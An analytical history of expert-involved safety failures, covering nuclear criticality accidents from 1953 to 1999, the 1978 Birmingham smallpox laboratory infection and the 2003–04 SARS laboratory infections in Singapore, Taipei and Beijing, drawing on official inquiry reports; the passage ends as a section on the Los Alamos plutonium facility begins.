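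Engineers describe vessels that leak enough neutrons as having "favorable geometry". Plants have to space these vessels apart because neutrons leaving one can enter its neighbor. The vessels can also change shape. At Novosibirsk in 1997, two flat tanks designed to be 100 millimeters thick had bulged to as much as 132 millimeters, and a uranium crust had built up inside them over many years. The tanks went critical six times in just over a day.

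More often, the liquid moved from a safe vessel to an unsafe one. In Idaho in 1959, an operator turned on an air supply too forcefully and started a siphon that carried about 200 liters from a bank of narrow tanks into a wide waste tank.

### Experts in the plants

The accident most relevant to expertise happened at Mayak on 2 January 1958. After two earlier accidents, the plant had set up a small team to measure critical masses in vessels like those its operators used. McLaughlin and colleagues call the team knowledgeable. That day the team had finished an experiment in a tank 75 centimeters wide and were draining it into narrow 6-liter bottles, a tedious step that the procedure required. They judged that the remaining liquid was far from critical and unbolted the tank. Three of them then picked it up to pour out the rest.

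The remaining solution was only about 13 centimeters deep. A layer that shallow required roughly four times as much uranium to go critical as a sphere would have. Lifting the tank changed the liquid's shape, and the three people's bodies reflected neutrons back into it. All three died within six days. A fourth person, standing 2.5 meters away, later went blind.

The reviewers say one of the causes was that the team did not know how strongly shape affects a shallow layer. But following the procedure would have protected them even without this specialist knowledge.

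Experts at Los Alamos had already identified the remedy before the criticality accident of December 1958. The criticality safety committee had reviewed the plutonium processing area about a month earlier, and the laboratory planned to replace its large tanks with narrow pipes. It expected this to take six to eight months, and considered its existing rules good enough for the meantime because they had worked for more than seven years. On the last working day of the year, an operator was looking into a 1,000-liter tank when the stirrer started. The plutonium-rich solvent on top formed a layer 203 millimeters thick, and it would have gone critical at 210. The stirrer thickened the layer enough to make it critical, and the operator died 36 hours later. The laboratory installed the narrow pipes before it restarted work, about six weeks after the accident.

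### Wood River Junction, 1964

United Nuclear Corporation opened a plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in March 1964 to recover highly enriched uranium from scrap. Its superintendent had ten years' experience in uranium processing. None of the nine operators had worked with nuclear material before, according to *Report of the AEC Technical Review Committee* (1964), the US Atomic Energy Commission's inquiry into the accident that followed. The manager responsible for nuclear safety worked in Missouri and never visited after the plant started up.

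The design drew on expert knowledge. The Division of Compliance's *Compliance Investigation Report* (1964), by the regulator's inspectors, records that the manager in Missouri had checked the calculations against the published *Nuclear Safety Guide*. Staff stored uranium solutions in 11-liter bottles 5 inches (13 centimeters) wide, narrow enough to be safe at any concentration.

The trouble began with trichloroethane (TCE), a solvent used to clean the uranium solution. The designers had expected one charge to last six months to a year, but it became contaminated in about a week. Nobody had written a procedure for recovering the uranium from used TCE, so the operators improvised. They added sodium carbonate to a bottle of the solvent and rocked the bottle across their shoulders, which was slow and tiring.

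In mid-July an operator suggested using a tank on the third floor where staff mixed sodium carbonate. The tank had a stirrer and was 18 inches (46 centimeters) wide. His supervisor agreed, on condition that the TCE contained no more than 800 parts per million of uranium, a concentration at which the method was safe. A second supervisor also accepted the method. But the company had said in its license application that no uranium would go into this tank, and the license prohibited unapproved changes. Apparently nobody told the third supervisor or the superintendent. The third supervisor had already designed safe equipment for the job, and it was on the premises but not yet installed.

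Under the new method, using one wrong bottle could be fatal. On 23 July an evaporator clogged with uranium crystals. Workers dissolved them with steam and stored the liquid in the same kind of bottle that held used TCE. The liquid contained 256 grams of uranium per liter, more than 200 times the limit for the tank.

Robert Peabody, a former auto mechanic, was running the extraction columns the next evening. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, he asked whether he should wash some TCE, and his supervisor told him it was unnecessary. He went ahead anyway, perhaps because he wanted an empty bottle, and carried a bottle up to the third floor. He poured it into the tank, which already held about 41 liters of sodium carbonate solution. When he had almost finished, he saw a flash. About a fifth of the liquid flew out, some of it as high as the ceiling, and he fell, either because it knocked him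 down or because it startled him. He ran from the building. He had received a dose of about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later.

It is still unclear how Peabody took the wrong bottle. Labels at the plant were unreliable because solvent on the bottles loosened the glue and later the tape, so staff ended up using rubber bands. Shortly before the accident, Peabody had complained that some bottles had the wrong labels. Yet this bottle was labeled as concentrated liquor from the evaporator, and it seems to have stood on a separate cart behind ropes. The Atomic Energy Commission's committee could not reconcile these facts with his statement that he thought he had TCE. Bad labeling alone therefore does not explain the mistake, although better control of concentrated uranium might have prevented it.

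The superintendent and the shift supervisor went in about an hour and three-quarters later to drain the tank. The superintendent switched off the stirrer and left the room. The stirrer had been spinning the liquid into a whirlpool, and the hollow in the middle let neutrons escape. As the hollow closed, the solution probably went critical again. The alarm could not warn them because it was still sounding from the first burst. Nobody realized what had happened until specialists estimated the two men's doses, about 60 and 100 rad. The Division of Compliance reported that one clue was the silver coins in the superintendent's pocket, which neutrons had made radioactive.

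The two men probably caused the second accident while trying to prevent one. The Atomic Energy Commission's committee, whose members included Hugh Paxton of Los Alamos, recommended that after a criticality accident nobody disturb the system, except to save a life, until competent people have made a plan.

The committee also criticized the company's training, communication and lack of audits, but did not mention in its conclusions that the regulator had been absent as well. McLaughlin and colleagues point out that 131 days after startup, no regulator had visited the plant.

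### Tokaimura, 1999

Thirty-five years later, workers at the JCO company's plant in Tokaimura, Japan, also poured uranium solution from a small container into a tank about 45 centimeters wide. They were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor. The license required them to mix the solution in tall, narrow columns, but the columns' drain was only about 10 centimeters above the floor, which made it hard to fill the product containers. The wide tank was easier to empty and had a stirrer.

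The rules limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium, but the workers poured multiple batches into the same tank, which went critical as they added the seventh. The reaction continued for about 20 hours, until teams drained the tank's cooling jacket, where water had been reflecting neutrons back into the tank. Two workers died, one after 82 days and the other after 210.

The company's own written procedure already departed from the license by telling workers to dissolve the uranium in steel buckets to save about an hour. The license described a criticality accident as not credible, so the site had no alarm system designed for one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed with Japan's government that inadequate regulatory oversight was one of the root causes (*NRC Review of the Tokai-mura Criticality Accident*, 2000).

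### How far the rate fell

The dates of the 22 accidents cluster in the late 1950s and early 1960s:

| | 1957–1965 | 1966–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 9 | 3 |
| United States | 6 | 1 |
| Britain and Japan | 0 | 2 |
| All accidents | 15 | 6 |
| Years | 9 | 34 |
| Accidents per year | 1.7 | 0.18 |

The remaining accident happened at Mayak in 1953. The rate fell a little over ninefold, which McLaughlin and colleagues round to tenfold. If the first period started in 1953, the fall would be about sevenfold.

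Chance probably doesn't explain the fall. If an accident had been equally likely in every year from 1957 to 1999, the probability that 15 or more of the 21 would occur in the first nine years is about one in a million. That figure somewhat overstates the case against chance, because the periods were chosen with the accident dates already known. But the number of accidents also dropped sharply in both the Soviet Union and the United States.

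The fall was probably larger than the records show, because early plants that lacked alarms may have had small bursts that nobody noticed. The operators at Mayak in 1953 did not recognize their accident, and it became known only because one of them became ill.

### What changed

McLaughlin and colleagues credit four changes for the fall in the accident rate. Plants appointed staff whose main job was criticality safety, which at Mayak had once been left to a physicist in his spare time. These specialists could work out what might go wrong and help operators recognize it.

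Before 1953, nearly all Soviet vessels were wide, to maximize production. By 1968 the plants had also replaced more than 95 percent of them with vessels whose shape made an accidental chain reaction less likely, although this cost money and slowed the work.

The experimenters who had drafted written guidance for the plants worked with plant specialists to publish the first *Nuclear Safety Guide* in 1957, and many of them went on to write national standards in the mid-1960s. Some of their colleagues had broken such rules, but a table of safe diameters still protects operators who have no contact with physicists. The experimenters' knowledge improved safety most when it was turned into rules and equipment that other people could use.

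Finally, senior managers began to treat criticality as their responsibility. This is hard to count as a separate cause, because they mainly paid for the specialists, the vessels and better measurements of critical mass.

### Did the reforms cause the fall?

The review does not state how much material the plants handled each year, but it does report that most of the accidents happened at the height of the Cold War, when governments wanted high production above all. Part of the fall in the accident rate may therefore reflect less work, or less hurried work. Less work alone would explain the whole fall only if the amount of work had shrunk about ninefold after 1965.

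The reviewers were also criticality specialists, so their profession stood to benefit from the conclusions that plants needed more such specialists and that no analyst had miscalculated. The Russian authors worked at the institute that housed the plants' regulator. The reviewers did criticize regulators, and their account may still be right, but none of them had much reason to look for evidence that specialists made little difference.

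Site histories help a little to separate the causes. The Siberian Chemical Combine had three accidents between 1961 and 1963. In 1964 it replaced nearly all the vessels in the facility where the third had happened, and it reported no other accident until 1978. In the two or three years after its 1965 accident, Mayak replaced most of the process equipment where that accident had happened. It had one more accident, in 1968, in the improvised 60-liter vessel.

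The Siberian accident of 1978 involved solid plutonium ingots, so narrow tanks offered no protection. Workers kept the ingots in containers lined with neutron-absorbing cadmium. The limit at that workstation was one ingot per container, but each container could hold more than a critical mass. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the plant had assumed that workers would not grossly overload a container "because of their proficiency and discipline". Under pressure to finish quickly, an operator asked a colleague for help without permission. The colleague moved the wrong ingot, and the operator, without checking, put a fourth ingot into a container. The operator saw a flash and later lost both arms up to the elbows.

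This sequence fits the view that vessel shape explains much of the fall in the accident rate, since the accidents after the replacements happened where the new vessels offered no protection. But the evidence comes from only two sites, and both were also gaining specialists and written rules in the same years.

*Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), by the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, also attributes the fall in the accident rate to standards, sturdier designs, better hazard assessment and closer oversight, but does not try to measure their separate effects. As of October 2020, the committee knew of no criticality accident anywhere since Tokaimura. At the 1966–1999 rate, the plants would have had between three and four accidents in those 21 years, with about a 2 or 3 percent chance of none. The rate has therefore probably fallen further, unless the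 plants were doing much less work.

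## The Birmingham smallpox laboratory, 1978

The virologist who ran the smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school had helped to write the national code for handling pox viruses, which the laboratory had to follow. At the nuclear plants, by contrast, specialists wrote rules for operators who knew less than they did. In August 1978 a photographer who worked on the floor above the laboratory caught smallpox. She is the last person known to have died of the disease.

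Janet Parker, the 40-year-old photographer, fell ill on 11 August. A doctor mistook her rash for a drug reaction, so she did not reach hospital until 24 August. That evening Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, examined fluid from her blisters under an electron microscope and saw the brick-shaped particles typical of pox viruses. Bedson took his own life in early September, before investigators could interview him. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered.

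Most of the evidence comes from the report of the official inquiry led by the microbiologist R. A. Shooter, *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980). The laboratory closed as soon as doctors diagnosed Parker, so Shooter's team never saw it at work and relied on its records, physical tests and what the staff told them. Four of the team's six members also belonged to the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which had recommended approving the laboratory. They had a motive to defend that recommendation, so their conclusion that it was wrong carries some weight.

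### Bedson's standing

By 1978 smallpox no longer occurred naturally, but virologists worried that animals might carry viruses almost identical to it. Bedson was an international authority on telling such viruses apart. The World Health Organization (WHO) helped fund his work and considered it vital to the eradication campaign. He also belonged to the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which advised the British government on whether laboratories were fit to handle the most dangerous organisms.

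Bedson headed the university's microbiology department and was the smallpox laboratory's safety officer. From 1977 he also chaired the committee that oversaw dangerous organisms across the university, which did not meet after February of that year. He was one of the three inspectors when the committee inspected departments, including his own, in 1975. The inspectors found a fault in the smallpox laboratory and recommended a change. But the laboratory had no independent safety function, meaning dedicated safety staff who do not report to the people responsible for output. The department's two other safety officers had no duties in the smallpox laboratory.

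After Bedson became acting head of department in October 1975, teaching and administration kept him away from laboratory work. A technician with about 11 years' experience and a research student did most of the smallpox work. The student told Shooter that Bedson had never supervised her while she handled live smallpox virus, and Shooter found no sign that she had received formal training in the special precautions. A trainee who had come straight from school was allowed to handle the virus after nine months.

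Bedson vaccinated the department himself, and Shooter found that he did so rigorously. Laboratory staff were vaccinated every year and everyone else in the department every two years. The failures were mostly in work he had delegated. The case is therefore weak evidence that a brilliant virologist is careless in his own laboratory work. It more strongly suggests that Bedson's skill did not make work safe when he wasn't supervising it.

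### Work outside the cabinet

The smallpox room was about 8 feet (2.4 meters) square. It held a safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air inward and filters it before releasing it outdoors. The room opened onto the larger animal pox room, where staff worked on related viruses. The laboratory's rules allowed open handling of smallpox only in the cabinet.

The cabinet worked well. When Shooter's team sprayed harmless bacteria inside it, none escaped into either room. Its fan also kept air flowing into the smallpox room, though only while the door was shut. But the cabinet was too small for some of the work, so staff drew infected fluid from culture dishes on the open bench, sometimes from as many as 90 in a session. Drawing fluid this way can throw fine droplets into the air.

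The incubators, the freezer and one of the centrifuges were in the animal pox room. Staff went back and forth during experiments, wearing the gloves and gowns they had used with live virus and carrying containers whose outsides they had not disinfected. The rules required them to sterilize gowns after use, but they did so only once a week. They also ran the small steam sterilizer for 10 minutes instead of the 15 its makers specified, but tests showed that it still got far hotter than necessary to kill the virus.

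Meanwhile, the amount of virus had grown, and nobody had reconsidered the containment arrangements. A new method of identifying viruses by their proteins required more virus, and staff estimated that smallpox work had tripled by March 1977. In May 1978 Bedson obtained another 22 strains from a London laboratory, and the work then increased again, perhaps as much as tenfold.

Vaccination probably made the risk harder to see, because vaccinated laboratory staff who breathed in a little virus would seldom fall ill. Years without a case among them were therefore weak evidence that the virus was staying in the room. People on the floor above did not have the same protection, and Parker had last been vaccinated in 1966. The university had decided in 1973 to offer vaccination throughout the medical school, but staff in Parker's department could not remember being offered it. Bedson's written safety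 instructions, including a version he sent to the WHO in 1978, still stated that other departments were offered vaccination.

### A half-day visit in 1976

Britain had tightened its controls after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and two people died. The new code called for an airlock, a shower, changing rooms and a sterilizer with doors on both sides of the laboratory wall. The Birmingham laboratory had none of these. But the advisory group could relax the code, and in February 1976 it sent an inspector to Birmingham to assess whether it should do so there.

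The inspector stayed for half a day and saw no smallpox work, although the laboratory's day book recorded a good deal of it that day. He accepted Bedson's assurances that staff used the cabinet, changed their gowns and washed their hands. He did not ask about cultures or centrifuges, so he did not learn that the work required people to keep leaving the room. In his report, he described Bedson as experienced and conscientious, and judged that the drill for containing the virus "more than makes up for the lack of shower and changing facilities."

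The inspector also recorded that Bedson was the only person doing smallpox research at the time. The student told Shooter that she had begun smallpox work in 1975. If she remembered correctly, the inspector's record was already wrong when he wrote it.

The inspector also did not mention an outbreak in 1966, when 73 people in the region caught a milder form of smallpox. The first was probably a photographer who worked in the same studio that Parker later used. The laboratory had been growing the milder virus 8 to 11 days before he fell ill, which fits the disease's usual incubation period. Two outside experts looked at the laboratory's precautions and were satisfied, but nobody held a formal inquiry into how he had caught it. Shooter thought the laboratory was the likely source, though by 1978 it was too late to prove it.

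The government approved the laboratory in September 1976, on the advisory group's recommendation, and asked Bedson to seek fresh clearance if the staff, facilities or work changed significantly. All the changes described above should have led him to do so, but he did not. No British authority inspected the laboratory again before Parker fell ill.

### What the WHO knew

The WHO knew more about the building's shortcomings. It was trying to reduce the number of laboratories that held smallpox, and in September 1977 it refused to make Birmingham one of its official centers. Bedson proposed to finish his smallpox work by the end of 1978, and the WHO agreed. In March 1978 he wrote that "our facilities in no way match" the WHO's standard and that improving them would not be justified for so short a time. Three weeks before the WHO's inspectors arrived, the head of its smallpox unit replied that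 "the expected benefit of your work far exceeds the minimal risk".

The inspectors visited on 4 May and reported "considerable reservations" about facilities and practices. They recommended wearing gloves for all infectious work in the cabinet and banned sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth. Bedson answered that mouth pipetting had not been used with smallpox for about ten years and that the inspectors had seen it with a less dangerous virus. Asked to assess the risk, he wrote that it "must be minimal", partly because the scale of the work had declined since 1973, but Shooter found that the scale had grown. The 22 new strains had arrived a week before Bedson wrote this letter.

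One of the inspectors agreed that the risk was probably minimal, but advised that the laboratory should meet the standard or give up smallpox as soon as possible. The WHO passed this on in a letter dated 1 August. Bedson was on holiday and did not see it until late that month, when Parker was already ill. Neither he nor the WHO had told the British government or the university about the inspectors' concerns.

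### How did the virus reach Parker?

The laboratory was almost certainly the source of Parker's infection. No other smallpox was known in the world, and the virus taken from her was indistinguishable from Abid, a strain that staff were growing in late July. How the virus reached her is disputed.

Shooter thought the most probable route was a service duct. Parker often ordered supplies by telephone from a room directly above the animal pox room, where she sat near a badly fitting panel on the duct connecting the two rooms. In airflow tests, a tracer released in the laboratory reached the telephone room. Shooter favored this route because it could explain why Parker alone caught the disease, but also thought a colleague who visited both the laboratory and her studio might have carried the virus on hands or clothes.

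The inquiry drew attention to 25 July, when staff were handling Abid and Parker placed an unusually large number of orders. Infection that day would mean an incubation period of 17 days, the longest in the range Shooter gives, while the usual period is 10 to 12 days. This makes the coincidence weaker evidence for the duct theory, but the theory does not depend on that date, because staff also used Abid on 28 July and 1 August.

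Britain's Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university. Expert witnesses, including the virologists Kevin McCarthy, Allan Downie and Keith Dumbell, testified that the duct route was highly improbable. They calculated that staff would have had to draw off 53,700 liters of virus fluid for a single particle to reach the telephone room, which would have taken 20,000 years at the rate the staff worked. In October 1979 magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons.

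These witnesses knew smallpox as well as anyone, but they had ties to the laboratory. Downie was one of the two experts who had approved its precautions in 1966, and Dumbell had published with Bedson and supplied the 22 strains. Their calculation also covered fluid drawn from dishes but not the centrifuge, which Shooter had also suspected. Still, their estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the theory to be plausible with the dishes as the source. There is also evidence that engineers loosened the duct panels while fumigating the building after the outbreak, in which case Shooter's tests measured leaks that did not exist in July.

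For a book published in 2018, the microbiologist Mark Pallen reexamined the court transcripts and interviewed people involved. He rejected Shooter's account of the virus's route and proposed another explanation. Mortimer (2018) reviewed the book and drew from it a warning that scientists should not let personal involvement in a field cloud their judgement about safety.

### What survives without the route

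The university argued that the court's decision cleared it of all fault and that much of Shooter's assessment was wrong. But without the magistrates' reasons, nobody can tell whether they doubted the account of the laboratory's practices or only the account of how Parker became infected.

The findings about oversight are the best supported, because Shooter reprinted many of the documents behind them, including the inspector's report, the conditions of approval and the letters between Bedson and the WHO. The findings about bench work rest mainly on interviews. Staff had little reason to invent lapses that reflected badly on themselves, but the university contested these findings in court, and no outsider had watched the practices that worried Shooter most.

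The Shooter inquiry's conclusion that no virus would have escaped if staff had followed the existing rules does depend on how the virus got out. It may be true, but without knowing the route, it is hard to be confident about which precaution would have stopped the virus.

Shooter's argument for physical barriers is stronger. If staff had been required to shower and change every time they left the smallpox room, they could not easily have made a habit of leaving it to use a centrifuge. The advisory group had accepted good staff as a substitute for equipment, much like the Siberian plant that trusted its workers' "proficiency and discipline".

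### Trust, self-reporting and the closing date

The advisory group's trust in Bedson is documented. The inspector listed his reputation first among the reasons for approval, and the group cited the skill and experience of the staff. It is less certain how much his reputation affected the decision, because many experts believed that smallpox work was safe without the full set of barriers and might have approved a less famous virologist with the same facilities.

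Overseers' reliance on the laboratory's own statements is even better documented. The advisory group depended on Bedson to report changes, and the WHO asked him to assess his own risks. Even after Parker's diagnosis, the university and the local health authority put him on the committee looking for the source of her infection. He told the committee that the nature of the laboratory's work had not changed for several months.

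The evidence that the closing date caused haste is more mixed. Shooter noted an apparent sense of urgency, and Bedson's letters show that he wanted to finish as many comparisons as he could before he had to stop. But the amount of work had already tripled by March 1977, months before anyone set a date, and the student had been working unsupervised since she began. So the deadline may have worsened problems that already existed.

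The date more clearly affected the premises, because both Bedson and the WHO treated it as a reason not to improve them. A shortage of money may also have contributed. Mortimer calls the group inadequately funded, though Shooter found no evidence that the university had refused or delayed a request for safety equipment.

### Rules and stocks after 1978

The advisory group's controls had been voluntary. Shooter recommended requiring laboratories to notify the authorities before they held the most dangerous pathogens, and reviewing those laboratories every year. Inspectors were to work from a detailed checklist, examine laboratory records and interview the people who would do the work, instead of relying on the person in charge. Regulations made notification compulsory in 1981, and a new advisory committee replaced the old group.

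A British survey in the mid-1970s found 19 establishments holding smallpox virus. Three still had it in July 1978, and by the end of the year only St Mary's Hospital Medical School in London did. Shooter argued that containment alone could never guarantee safety and wanted that laboratory moved out of the crowded city. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* reports that two facilities worldwide now keep the virus, although forgotten vials turned up in a US government building in 2014.

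## SARS infections from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, 2003 to 2004

In 2003 a new coronavirus caused an epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia that killed 774 of the 8,098 people known to have caught it. The WHO declared the epidemic over on 5 July 2003. Like smallpox in 1978, SARS had stopped spreading between people, but laboratories still held the virus. Over the next ten months, workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught it.

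About a fifth of the epidemic's patients had been health workers, so virologists would have known the virus was dangerous. In *Laboratory Containment of SARS Virus*, Lim, Ng and Tsang (2006) attribute all three incidents to poor laboratory practice rather than physical failure of containment. The investigations only partly support that explanation.

### Singapore: a contaminated sample

The Singapore patient was a 27-year-old third-year doctoral student at the National University of Singapore. He studied West Nile virus, partly at the government's Environmental Health Institute, which specialized in mosquito-borne diseases. During the epidemic, the institute had also agreed to grow live SARS virus for researchers developing diagnostic kits, according to Singapore's Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency's *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003). The institute's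 biosafety level 3 laboratory had been open for only nine months when the SARS work began.

On 23 August 2003 the student worked there with a frozen sample of West Nile virus. He developed a fever three and a half days later. The Ministry of Health appointed an 11-member panel under Antony Della-Porta, a WHO biosafety expert, to investigate. *Biosafety and SARS Incident in Singapore September 2003* (Della-Porta, Chew and colleagues, 2003) reports that the sample tested positive for both West Nile and SARS, and that the virus from the student closely matched the only SARS strain the institute grew. The panel concluded that he had most likely caught SARS from accidental contamination in the laboratory. Live SARS virus had certainly been in the room two days before he worked there, but the institute's records did not show whether anyone had it there that day, so the panel could not reconstruct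 how the contamination had happened.

The student had no reason to think he was handling SARS. The institute required masks only for SARS work, so someone following its rules could have handled this sample without one.

The panel found many other weaknesses. The safety manual had three pages on the level 3 laboratory, and one of them was a floor plan. The laboratory had no gauge to show whether its air pressure was low enough to keep air flowing inward, and no freezer for its own virus stocks. People could work there alone. The panel also judged the institute's training insufficient, but did not say how long it lasted. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a review Demaneuf wrote for a group that investigates the origins of Covid-19, adds that the student had never worked at level 3 before and got 20 minutes of training.

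It also criticized the supervisor for failing to make sure the student was properly trained and had a safe place to work. Supervisors tended to assume that a host laboratory would take care of safety, partly because so many of Singapore's microbiologists had trained or worked at the same university. British inspectors had similarly relied on Bedson's reputation.

The student visited a general practitioner, a hospital emergency department and a Chinese physician before the hospital admitted him on 3 September. He tested positive on 8 September, 13 days after his fever began. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* praised the hospital for detecting the case swiftly, although its emergency department had seen him once without admitting him. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts 84 contacts of his, none of whom caught the disease. AFP's *Environment chief apologises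 for latest Singapore SARS case* (2003) reports that the environment minister apologized and took full responsibility.

### Taipei: a leaking waste bag

Three months later, a senior scientist at a much stricter laboratory caught SARS. Lieutenant Colonel Chan, aged 44, worked at the military's Institute of Preventive Medicine, which had Taiwan's only level 4 laboratory. He was studying how Chinese medicinal herbs affect the SARS virus.

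On 6 December 2003 Chan opened a closed cabinet and found that a plastic waste bag had leaked a little liquid, according to BioSpace's *Taiwan Says Scientist Likely Got SARS In Lab Slip*. An investigator told the Associated Press that Chan assumed the bag had been leaking for several days and put it on a trash cart. Investigators believed he thought the virus was no longer infectious. They later found traces of the virus on the handle of an alcohol spray bottle and on a switch.

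It is unclear whether Chan wore protective gear. The head of Taiwan's health department first said that Chan had worn none (Taipei Times, 2003), but two days later the investigator said that they still had to ask Chan about gloves and a gown. The laboratory's design meant that staff did not need to wear such gear constantly, presumably because the cabinets kept the virus away from them. Once Chan opened the cabinet, his safety depended on how he cleaned up.

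吳, 柯 and colleagues (2005), officials at Taiwan's disease control agency, write in *九十三年國內生物安全第三等級以上實驗室管理實務* that Chan did not follow the standard procedure for dealing with the leak, and that the facilities and equipment were not at fault. Experts from the WHO, the United States and Japan later inspected Taiwan's high-containment laboratories. They generally thought the buildings and equipment were good, but that training and emergency response needed improvement.

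Chan flew to a conference in Singapore the day after the leak. Time's *SARS Gets Loose in the Lab* reports that the authorities believed he had cleaned up hurriedly because he had a plane to catch. The investigator quoted by the Associated Press blamed a heavy workload instead, and the disease control officials mention neither. Haste may have contributed, but Chan's apparent belief that the virus was dead would be enough to explain what he did and why he did not cancel the trip.

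The Taipei researcher's fever began on 10 December, the day he returned to Taiwan. According to his father, he knew early on that he might have SARS, but did not want to cause panic or disgrace Taiwan. He stayed at home for six days while his father brought him food, and tested positive on 17 December. His expertise probably helped him suspect the disease sooner than the Singapore student's doctors did, but it did not lead him to report it. The authorities quarantined more than 100 people in Taiwan and Singapore, none of whom caught SARS.

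Taiwan later required SARS researchers to sign a declaration before traveling abroad, stating that they had a normal temperature and had not been involved in a laboratory accident or violation in the previous ten days. This would have stopped Chan only if he had regarded the leak as an accident and been willing to admit it. The American and Japanese experts addressed the reluctance to admit accidents by advising that people be encouraged to report incidents instead of being punished.

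### Beijing: virus that was supposed to be dead

The National Institute of Virology in Beijing had been experimenting with both live SARS virus and inactivated virus, which is treated so that it can no longer infect anyone. A 26-year-old postgraduate student fell ill in late March 2004 after two weeks there, according to CIDRAP's *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004). A 31-year-old postdoctoral researcher fell ill in mid-April. A WHO spokesman said the two had apparently been infected in separate incidents (Walgate, *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice*).

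The authorities reported the outbreak on 22 April, about four weeks after the student fell ill. Fleck's *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* reports that it infected nine people and killed one of them. Two of the nine had worked at the institute, so the other seven caught SARS outside it. Lim and colleagues count three rounds of person-to-person transmission.

Investigators were puzzled at first, because neither researcher was known to have worked with live virus. *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*, in Infection Control Today, reports the WHO's later finding that the most likely cause was staff using inactivated virus in a general laboratory without testing whether the inactivation had worked. A laboratory can test this by putting some of the treated material on living cells and checking whether any virus grows. The US Centers for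 Disease Control and Prevention made a similar mistake with anthrax ten years later.

Blood tests showed that two more people from the same laboratory had had SARS. Both seem to have fallen ill in early February, more than two months before the authorities reported the outbreak. They bring the total to 11 cases, four of them among the institute's staff and students.

Sources disagree about the containment level of the Beijing laboratory. Lim and colleagues put all three incidents in level 3 or level 4 laboratories, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* calls the Beijing one level 3. WHO investigators traced all four Beijing infections to a general laboratory, and their finding is more convincing because they visited the institute.

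In 2005 the institute's director described its response at a conference in Beijing. Two Taiwanese officials, 吳 and 吳 (2006), summarized the talk in *參加實驗室生物安全國際研討會報告*. They write that the authorities had held people responsible for the accident, but do not name those people. The institute had also inventoried its SARS samples, separated offices from laboratories and moved its graduate students' housing.

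### Comparing the three

| | Singapore | Taipei | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Government institute for mosquito-borne disease | Military medical institute | National virology institute |
| Biosafety level | 3 | 4 | General laboratory |
| People infected at work | Doctoral student | Senior scientist | Postgraduate student, postdoctoral researcher and two others |
| Likely cause | West Nile sample contaminated with SARS | Improper clean-up of leaked waste | Untested inactivation |
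| Time from first fever | 13 days to a positive test | 7 days to a positive test | About four weeks to a public report |
| Onward cases | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Neither seniority nor strict containment was enough to prevent infection. Whether either lowered the risk cannot be determined from the three incidents without a count of the students and senior scientists who handled the virus.

In each incident, people apparently thought the material they were handling contained no live SARS virus, whereas Slotin knew what his core could do. A virologist who knows that SARS is dangerous can still take few precautions with a sample that is supposed to be West Nile virus or dead SARS virus. More experience might even make this worse, if it makes someone more confident in judging when a virus is dead. Chan may be an example, but he is one case, and the investigators were inferring what he had thought.

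Other weaknesses were less widely shared. The Singapore panel criticized lone working and weak supervision, while the main problem after Chan's infection was that he hid his illness. All three places were slow to recognize the disease, and the delay probably mattered most in Beijing. Lim and colleagues report that SARS patients shed little virus in the first few days and the most at 12 to 14 days. Chan reached hospital after six days and the Singapore student after eight, probably before either was most infectious. Luck may also have helped prevent spread, particularly to Chan's family.

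Lim and colleagues attribute the infections to failures of practice rather than of containment, which fits Taipei best. The Singapore panel found faults in the building as well as in how people worked, and recommended closing the laboratory until the institute had fixed them. The general laboratory in Beijing lacked the containment required for live SARS virus, so good bench technique could have given only partial protection.

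吳 and 吳 report that foreign specialists at the 2005 conference did not want universities to produce experts with great learning and superb technique who were the worst at following biosafety rules. The specialists proposed making biosafety a compulsory university subject. Their remark shows that people in the field worried about brilliant but careless colleagues, but it included no figures on how common such people were.

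### Laboratories that handled SARS without a known infection

These three failures do not show how often laboratories handled SARS safely. The Singapore panel also inspected two other level 3 laboratories, so its report allows a small comparison. Singapore General Hospital had been the country's main SARS testing laboratory during the epidemic and had grown the virus from patients' samples. The panel found that the hospital's level 3 laboratory was correctly designed and its staff were well informed about safety, but objected that they also did less hazardous work there under different rules. The Defence Science Organisation had processed patients' samples without growing the virus. It required people to work in pairs and to notify a manager before they went in and when they finished.

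Neither of these laboratories had a known SARS infection, which fits the view that training and supervision help. But the inspectors already knew where the infection had happened, which may have made them judge the institute more harshly.

Hong Kong allowed three laboratories to work with live SARS virus, and audits in 2004 found that its SARS testing laboratories generally met the safety requirements. Taiwan had four laboratories that could grow the virus in 2003, including Chan's. With the institute and the hospital in Singapore, that makes nine laboratories, two of which had a known infection. Singapore and Taiwan are in this sample because they had accidents, so two in nine is not a usable accident rate.

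There is no reliable worldwide figure to replace it. In 2006 Lim and colleagues still described finding the many laboratories that held SARS material as a "formidable challenge". They also note that many laboratories handled infectious samples during the epidemic without reporting any staff infections. This is encouraging, but some infections may have gone unnoticed. While SARS was spreading in a city, doctors could easily have assumed that a laboratory worker had caught it elsewhere. The two February infections in Beijing were discovered only because investigators tested people's blood months later.

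## The Los Alamos plutonium facility, 2011 to the present

In 2000 Los Alamos National Laboratory published McLaughlin and colleagues' review of criticality accidents, which some of the laboratory's specialists had helped write. In 2011 a worker in its plutonium facility broke three criticality controls by laying eight plutonium rods side by side for a photograph. Nobody was hurt. Within two years most of the laboratory's criticality specialists had left, and its director had stopped work in the facility.

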